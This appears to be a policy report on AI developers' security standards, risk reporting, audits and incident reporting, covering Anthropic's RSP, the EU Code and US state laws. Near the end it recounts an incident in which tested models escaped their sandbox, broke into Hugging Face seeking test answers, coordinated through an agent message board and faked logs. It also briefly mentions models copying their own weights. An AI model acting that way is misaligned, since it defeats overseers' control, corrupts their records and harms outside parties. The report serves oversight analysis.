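In May 2025, the security part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. States that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not add much to what such attackers could already do.

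Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and said it might lift the measures if further tests showed the model was less dangerous than feared.

Anthropic had published a non-binding list of planned controls in October 2024. By the time it activated the standard, it had added more than 100 controls to those it already had. Some protect the weights directly:

- An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
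- Limits on outgoing traffic make it slow to copy a file as large as a set of weights.
- The 2024 plan included decoys, among them fake model weights, to expose intruders.

The traffic limits rely on the size of a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and did not publish the rate.

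Other controls apply to people and places that may have nothing to do with the dangerous model:

- Work devices can run only approved software, and the company buys hardware from vetted suppliers.
- Staff log in through a central system with hardware keys, and get only the access that their roles need.
- Offices have layers of physical security and procedures for managing guests. The 2024 plan added regular sweeps for intruders and hidden surveillance equipment.
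- The plan also gave staff different clearance levels, trained them to recognise insider threats and created an executive council to oversee the security programme.
- Partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections.

Anthropic had expected to need between 5 and 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles. This was just within the range, and Anthropic counted it as meeting its commitment.

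Security staffing and rules about what software runs on an accountant's laptop apply to the whole company rather than to one model. If Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was safe after all, it could have withdrawn the filters fairly easily, but it would have had little reason to dismiss its new security engineers. Anthropic already had a security programme before ASL-3, and reaching the threshold raised the programme's standard. The threshold therefore mainly affected how much the company had to do and when.

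### The insiders Anthropic left out

On May 14, 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard in version 2.2 of the RSP. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. A footnote in version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's use of "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an insider's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has neither. A brilliant hacker in the finance department without such access is therefore a basic insider. Anthropic did not publish how many employees fell into each group.

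Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the weapons danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many requests, was more likely to lead to this. Only a few employees might be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. Second, for models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the main fear was that the AI would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without anyone stealing its weights.

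Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the change soon after Anthropic announced ASL-3. He argued that the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff, and that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against criminal gangs but not against its own staff, because gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account.

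ASL-3 required less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. RAND put insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates and treated reducing insider risk as a key goal of SL3, partly because the same measures stop outsiders who impersonate employees.

Anthropic's first reason also has a gap, because a single thief who publishes the weights can give the model to a large number of people. Anthropic explained in its ASL-3 report that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access that its weapons scenarios require. Jailbreaks may still be the more likely route, since they need no accomplice inside the company. That would be a reason to tackle jailbreaks first, but it wouldn't show that the danger from theft is negligible.

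The change affected Anthropic's commitments more than its practice. Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences against more sophisticated insiders were good enough. Employees with access to weights still needed a colleague's approval, however, and Anthropic said when it activated ASL-3 that it would keep improving those defences. It also recorded the change publicly.

### How DeepMind and OpenAI set their requirements

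Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its February 2025 framework. It recommended security broadly in line with SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. Models that can automate AI research may need stricter security because a thief might use them to build still more dangerous models.

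DeepMind recommended these levels for the whole industry, but warned that it might not adopt them itself unless other developers adopted similar protections.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists security practices for High models but does not tie them to a class of attacker. When OpenAI published the framework, it had no list of security practices for Critical models.

A list of required practices is easier to check than a standard that defines the attacker a company must withstand. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether employees use two-factor authentication, but can't easily establish whether the company could keep out ten professionals with a million dollars. But a company can complete every item on a list and still be easy to break into. Defining the attacker keeps attention on whether the defences work, provided that somebody tests them by attempting a break-in. The best arrangement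 probably combines a defined attacker, a list of minimum practices, and regular break-in attempts by hired testers.

### What version 3 of the RSP changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to meet a higher security standard when a model crossed a higher threshold. Version 3 of the policy replaced most of this requirement with three weaker arrangements.

Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. When it describes a security measure in a Risk Report, it must either follow that description or report noteworthy departures from it, so a lapse can be consistent with the policy if the company discloses it.

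Further improvements go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and promises to grade its progress openly. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it.

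One of Anthropic's goals was to start "moonshot" research projects on ambitious ways to protect AI systems against the best-resourced attackers. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. This was real progress, but a grade for starting the projects doesn't measure whether Anthropic can stop a foreign intelligence service, which is much harder.

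Anthropic now presents the most demanding security level as a recommendation to the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The exact level would depend on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Rivals that had accepted such a regime would not count as threats to each other's model weights.

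For automated research, Anthropic also recommends that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, explicitly including the chief executive, should be unable to cause a catastrophe. This contrasts sharply with the previous year's insider exclusion, though the recommendation applies to more capable models and Anthropic has not promised to follow it unilaterally.

Anthropic had thus moved close to DeepMind's position. Holden Karnofsky's explanation, that no company could reach such security quickly without stopping development, is plausible given how much RAND thought SL4 would reduce convenience and productivity. In effect, version 3 made part of the security duty more company-wide but less binding, since Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap whatever its models can do but can miss every goal in it without breaking the policy.

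### Commitment 6 of the EU Code

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty therefore covers data centres and hardware as well as software, but the Article does not define "adequate".

The sixth commitment of the Code of Practice sets out the security duty in more detail. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the duty lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so a Signatory that trained nothing for a year would still have to protect its existing models. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. A company at the frontier can't rely on this exemption for its best models.

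Each Signatory must first write a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This definition matches RAND's SL3 attacker almost word for word, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. A Signatory must set a higher goal if its models' current or expected abilities call for it.

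Appendix 4 then lists five groups of measures:

- **General security** covers the whole work network, with strong identity checks, email filtering, rules on portable devices and regular software updates.
- **Protection of unreleased weights** includes a register of every copy, encryption, and restricted access to data centres.
- **Control of the software that can reach the weights** includes a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access.
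- **Protection against insiders** includes background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights, and training in how to spot and report threats.
- **Assurance** includes outside reviews, simulated attacks, tests of employees' integrity, and monitoring of all networks and devices.

The first group and much of the last apply to the company as a whole. The other three focus on the weights, but they include measures that apply to people and buildings, such as background checks and locked doors. The appendix is also somewhat stricter than its minimum attacker would lead one to expect. For example, it includes integrity tests for employees, which RAND introduces only at SL4.

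A Signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and some measures apply only "as appropriate". It must justify any replacement in the report it gives the EU's AI Office on each model. In the same report, it describes how far its security follows recognised guidance, including RAND's. Outsiders see much less, because the Signatory can remove sensitive details from anything it publishes.

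The Code defines insider threats much more broadly than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. Its examples include senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and it also covers accidental leaks. Unlike the ASL-3 standard, it makes no exception for people who already have access to the weights, who are the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its Security Goal had to address these insiders even though its voluntary policy excluded them.

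AI models also count as insiders. A model might copy its own weights out of the company or interfere with another model's training, so Signatories must run models in isolated environments and check training data for signs of tampering. Such behaviour seems more plausible now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they approach "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. Because the law includes internal parties, the framework must cover employees. But the law does not set a security level, define an attacker or list any practice the company must adopt.

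The same is true of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three laws require a developer to describe its own practices, but none sets a standard for whether those practices are adequate.

The descriptions still have legal force because developers must follow what they publish, although in Illinois this duty starts in 2028. A company that promises two-person approval for access to model weights breaks the law if it grants access with only one person's approval, but a promise of "industry-standard security" commits it to very little. California also lets developers remove details from the published document to protect their cybersecurity. This is reasonable because a full description would help attackers, but it makes vague promises harder for the public to detect.

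Legislators had considered stricter requirements. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections suited to a model's risks, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar standard. Neither bill set a numbered security level, but under either one a court could have found a developer's security inadequate even if the developer had done everything it promised.

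A separate RAND study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care identified four foundations of a working security regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The state laws provide for fines, and Illinois will add yearly audits, but the laws appear to lack security requirements against which to judge a company's measures. An auditor who has only the company's own description to work from can report that the measures were properly carried out even if they are weak.

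Leaving out a fixed standard has some advantages, because security advice goes out of date quickly. A legislature that had written RAND's 2024 measures into law would already need to revise them. A statute could avoid this problem by defining the kind of attacker companies must defend against and letting them choose the methods, as the Code largely does.

### Secrets that are not weights

The most valuable thing to steal might be an algorithmic secret, an unpublished technique that makes models cheaper to train or more capable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that stole a few years' worth of such techniques could save a great deal of time and money.

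These secrets are harder to guard than weights because limits on outgoing traffic can't stop an employee from describing an idea to someone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and staff who are easily tricked. The main defence the report recommends is dividing information so that few people know the whole of any important technique.

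Protecting secrets therefore depends almost entirely on how a company is run, yet the laws barely address it. SB 53's security clause and the asset-specific parts of the Code's appendix cover only unreleased weights. The Code's general measures, such as secure logins, protect secrets incidentally. Anthropic's 2024 plan went further by restricting staff access to training techniques, but its ASL-3 standard concentrated on weights and left other intellectual property to the company's wider security programme.

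Putting weights first makes some sense because a terrorist group could use stolen weights almost at once, while a stolen training method is of little use without the chips and engineers to apply it. The main concern with stolen methods is therefore well-funded rivals and states. A law aimed mainly at misuse by small groups can reasonably leave out secrets such as training methods, but a law aimed at an international race to build dangerous AI should cover them.

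Compartmentalising information makes leaks less likely, but it slows research. It also leaves fewer employees able to notice that something is wrong, which can weaken the internal scrutiny that the rest of a safety framework depends on. Anthropic cited the need for more compartmentalisation when it limited who could read its completely unredacted Risk Reports.

### How secure the developers are

Outsiders know little about how secure frontier developers are, partly because a company that published its weaknesses would invite attacks. The most direct estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate that no public source confirmed.

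If the estimate is right, some developers could not yet stop the attacker that the Code treats as a minimum, and none was close to stopping a determined state. Some may have improved since.

Anthropic's disclosures are more detailed but come from the company itself. In 2025 it held several recognised security certifications, and outside experts it had hired to review its ASL-3 design suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not publish the reviews. Certifications are useful evidence that a company has a functioning security programme, but they don't show that the programme would stop an attack by ten professionals.

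The clearest public evidence on insiders is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The thefts took place before Google had a safety framework, so they don't show how Google would cope today. But Google was already one of the world's most experienced companies in computer security, and an ordinary employee was still able to take technical secrets, though he didn't take model weights.

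## Internal reviews, outside audits and company-wide risk reports

Most evidence about whether a developer keeps to its safety framework comes from the developer itself. Outsiders have begun to check some of it, but they don't all check the same thing. A reviewer might ask any of three questions:

- **Procedure:** did the company do what its framework requires?
- **Adequacy:** would the framework control the risks if the company followed it?
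- **Risk:** how dangerous are the company's models and activities, and is that acceptable?

A company can run every test it promised and still overlook a danger that nobody thought to test for, and it can be a few days late on a deadline without making anyone less safe.

| Check | Who carries it out | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal review | Anthropic | Procedure |
| Anthropic's yearly outside review | A third party | Procedure |
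| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic | Risk |
| External review of a Risk Report | Outside experts | Risk, and the reasoning behind the rating |
| The EU Code's Framework assessment | The company | Procedure and adequacy, separately |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Procedure, including internal controls |

### Anthropic's compliance reviews

Anthropic promises in the RSP to review its implementation of the policy regularly, in addition to the yearly outside review of its procedures. The outside reviewer can check that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report and that the board received its quarterly updates, but doesn't have to judge whether the Risk Report was right. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results.

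The most detailed public findings are the four shortfalls in testing that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, including a round of evaluations it finished three days late. Anthropic argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and concluded that its rules needed more flexibility. As of May 2026, it had reported no further shortfalls on the page where it disclosed these, and no results from an outside compliance review.

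In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a more worrying lapse, an eleven-month gap in its misuse filters that it had not noticed before. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low".

A review limited to procedure would record the late tests of 2024, which broke a rule but probably endangered nobody. It might miss the gap in the filters, even though that gap could have helped someone build a weapon. The gap may not have broken the policy, which allows lapses in safeguards if Anthropic reports them.

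### From the single release to the whole company

Developers usually assess risk one release at a time and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In early February 2026, Anthropic was still extending this model-by-model approach with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research.

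Version 3 of the RSP, published two weeks later, made the company as a whole the subject of risk assessment. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its models and actions together. Under the current text, the report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model it has released to the public. They also cover any model only staff use that Anthropic determines could pose a significantly greater risk of sabotage or of runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

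For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must then rate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also review missed Roadmap goals, changes in its safeguards, and decisions since the last report to deploy internal models, and discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

A company-wide report can address dangers that a system card handles badly. If an AI agent with access to Anthropic's training code tried to sabotage the next model, the chance of harm would depend on the agent, on how closely staff monitored it, and on who reviewed its code. Anthropic's August report includes sections on monitoring internal use, reviewing code changes, and vetting models before staff use them.

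The reporting duty also applies to the company as a whole, because Anthropic would still have to publish at least two Risk Reports in a year even if it trained and released nothing. The policy does require an assessment of each covered model, but Anthropic may group similar ones.

In a progress report, METR (2025) also planned to assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the risk that such agents might start running without their developers' permission.

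Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports, partly because models can be dangerous before release and no other developer was explaining its decisions about internal models in a structured way. But they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this second condition. The Trust can also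 request a review at any other time.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may remove from their copy only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, although it can divide the sections among several reviewers. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. They can't disclose confidential information, but they may criticise Anthropic's conduct.

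This external review is strong, but it is required only in narrow circumstances. It also comes late, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic says it will work towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may later require this.

Employees provide another check, because Anthropic expects staff who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Since July 2026, though, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. The rest get a version with minimal redactions, so they can't object when the public version omits passages they haven't seen. Two hundred is still a large readership for a company's most sensitive secrets, and the same revision requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

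### Autumn 2026: has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and its reviewers had to decide whether the company had reached the threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress.

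For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at twice the normal rate. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

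Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because gains in AI multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year when computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain combined. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The ability to replace researchers is a property of a model, but a doubling in the pace of progress comes from a whole research programme, including its staff, computers and successive models. This second route to the threshold therefore depends on the company as a whole, although the policy calls it a capability threshold.

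#### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for its models. It told the public that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one set of Anthropic's figures.

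In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

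The public statement was accurate under Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would not have known from it how close the judgment was. A compliance review could have found nothing wrong with it. METR noticed the problem because it could compare the public text with the private one.

#### The November assessment

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models. The study examined the pace of work at a company, so it was closer to a company audit than to an ordinary model evaluation.

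Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On one composite of many benchmarks, METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times, while other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October.

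The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa identifies as the current RSO, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

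That is a reasonable concern, because a safety review that taught rivals how to accelerate would defeat its purpose. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something. Its terms had been weaker for a lighter review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a company's power to block a bad review can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it.

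#### What Anthropic declared

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave a personal opinion that the published version of the study was evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, it stated that the company had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

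Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the news. In the first version of the filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, while a promise in the RSP carries no comparable liability. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a good reason to keep the wording of the prospectus up to date.

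#### What the policy then required

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work in one place, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
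- make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined
- report progress on all of this in Risk Reports, with outside review

Most of this work is company-wide, and Anthropic had begun some of it before November. The policy sets no deadline for finishing it once the company crosses the threshold.

It is less clear whether Anthropic must now have an external review. The rule applies when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic based its determination on its rate of progress and on future models. It could argue that the company has met the threshold while none of its existing models has. That reading would be strained, because the policy describes the threshold as reflecting its definition of "highly capable" models. Still, it can be unclear whether a rule written about models applies when the trigger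 is a fact about the company.

Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead is unlikely to apply while its rivals are so close behind.

In its filing, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its plan for the threshold does not include such a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

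The episode gives some support to Anthropic's case for rewriting the RSP. The company had argued that severe automatic consequences discourage a developer from admitting that it has crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, it made the admission based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But the admission required much less of the company than it would have under the old rules, and the approaching share sale gave it another reason to be candid.

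### The EU Code's Framework assessment

The EU Code distinguishes more clearly than the RSP between whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from when it places a covered model on the EU market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, or safeguards that have become much less effective.

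For the adequacy part, the company considers whether its framework suits the systemic risks from its models. It must take into account how it develops and releases them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. For the adherence part, it lists each failure to follow the framework since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and any measures needed to keep following the framework. If it finds a risk of further failures, it must write a remediation plan.

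Anthropic's experience shows why the two parts belong together. A late round of tests would fall under adherence, and the company would have to explain the delay and prevent another. An unnoticed gap in the filters could justify starting an assessment early. If a company expected AI to double the pace of its research within a year, it would have to consider whether a framework written for slower progress was still good enough, even if it had followed that framework perfectly.

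The main weakness is that the company assesses itself. Measure 1.3 doesn't require an outside reviewer or a public report. The Code does require independent evaluators in many cases, but they test models rather than audit the company. A Signatory must send the EU's AI Office its framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them, and explain each change in a log. The Office can also demand other documents, so a company that assessed itself too favorably would run some risk of being caught.

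The assessment is a mixed duty. It begins when a company puts a sufficiently powerful model on the market, but it then covers the whole framework and recurs every year, even if the company releases nothing new.

### Audits in Illinois and New York

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From January 2028, yearly audits will cover the developer's compliance with the state's act, including its duty to follow its own published framework. They will also cover internal controls, such as the authority of senior staff. The developer must pay the auditor and publish part of the report.

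Auditors will find it hard to stay independent when the developer pays them. Financial auditors have the same problem. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred the auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, and required lead partners to rotate off an audit after five years. An AI auditor may depend even more on its clients, because there are few frontier developers and most of them also buy safety tests.

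Anthropic's rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports are a useful model. Reviewers may not have financial interests in the company, and they should have incentives to be candid. A team whose revenue and reputation depended entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify.

New York considered requiring audits before Illinois did. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Legislators removed the clause in 2025, and the act takes effect without it in January 2027. California also dropped an audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, before it passed SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to review its own framework at least once a year and to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

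The Illinois audit may still help the other two states. If a developer uses one framework in all three, an Illinois report that it broke a promise will also interest the attorneys general of California and New York. But the first reports are more than a year away, and California has required developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026.

### Do audits reward vague promises?

A company has a reason to promise less if it knows an auditor will check whether it follows its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both take three months and three days, the auditor will report a finding only against the first. Fines make this worse, because a lawyer who reviews the framework before publication will look for promises the company might break.

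Some evidence supports this worry. Anthropic loosened its rules on evaluations after the shortfalls of 2024, and in 2026 it replaced specific lists of future controls with a call for "strong" arguments. Anthropic had other reasons for both changes, but it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment means.

Auditors can report vagueness in a framework as a defect. California's draft audit clause of July 2025 would have required them to identify any part of a framework too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied. A company could then no longer get a clean report by making commitments too vague to test.

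Audits of rules a company wrote for itself can also work when the auditor has outside criteria for judging them. For example, many software companies commission SOC 2 audits to reassure customers about security. The company designs its own controls, and the auditor judges them against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. RAND's security levels and the more detailed measures in the EU Code are early versions of such criteria for frontier AI.

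A more precise commitment is not always better. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving the tests. A framework that commits a company to a bad method may be easy to audit but leave everyone less safe.

These replies support audits, but not audits that check only procedure. The objection still applies to the state laws, which set few standards for what a company writes in its framework. An Illinois auditor might catch a developer that lies about its tests or leaves its safety staff powerless. But the public still relies on reviewers such as METR to judge whether the tests are any good, and developers decide whether to invite those reviewers and how much of their evidence can be published.

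## Reporting incidents and in-house use of models to authorities

A developer can choose which outside reviewers to invite, but it has less choice about what the authorities learn when it must report incidents. These reports may also be due within days, when some of the evidence is already gone.

In recital (j) of the EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Signatories recognise that they can't track, document and report the relevant information "at the model level only in retrospect". The recital is one of the principles printed before the commitments. Evidence of what caused an incident is often scattered, and some may be lost or overwritten before the company knows about the incident. The company therefore needs a process for keeping records before an incident occurs.

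An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the problem. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off. It had cut the models off from the internet, except for a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, which they reasoned might hold the answers to the test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026).

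Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Some agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so anyone investigating after the attack had to work out which records to trust. A developer needs to have logs that its models can't alter, and staff who read them promptly, before an incident occurs.

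### What the EU Code requires

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, Signatories must track, document and report serious incidents, and give this work enough resources. They must also check outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

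The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They must cover the following, as far as the company knows it:

- when the incident happened, what harm it did and who suffered
- the chain of events, the model involved and the material that describes its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do
- the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
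- related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The root cause and the monitoring patterns can wait for later reports. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
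| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies get more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because an attack may still be spreading, and a few days' delay could make it too late for the authorities to contain it.

The reporting period starts when the Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, because it learns of its involvement later. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the five days would start when the developer linked the attack to its models, which could be long after the break-in.

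The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its documentation for at least five years. Recital (j) states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

Commitment 9 is a company-wide duty triggered by a Signatory's models. A Signatory that neither trained nor released a model for a year would still have to watch for harm from its existing models and be ready to report it.

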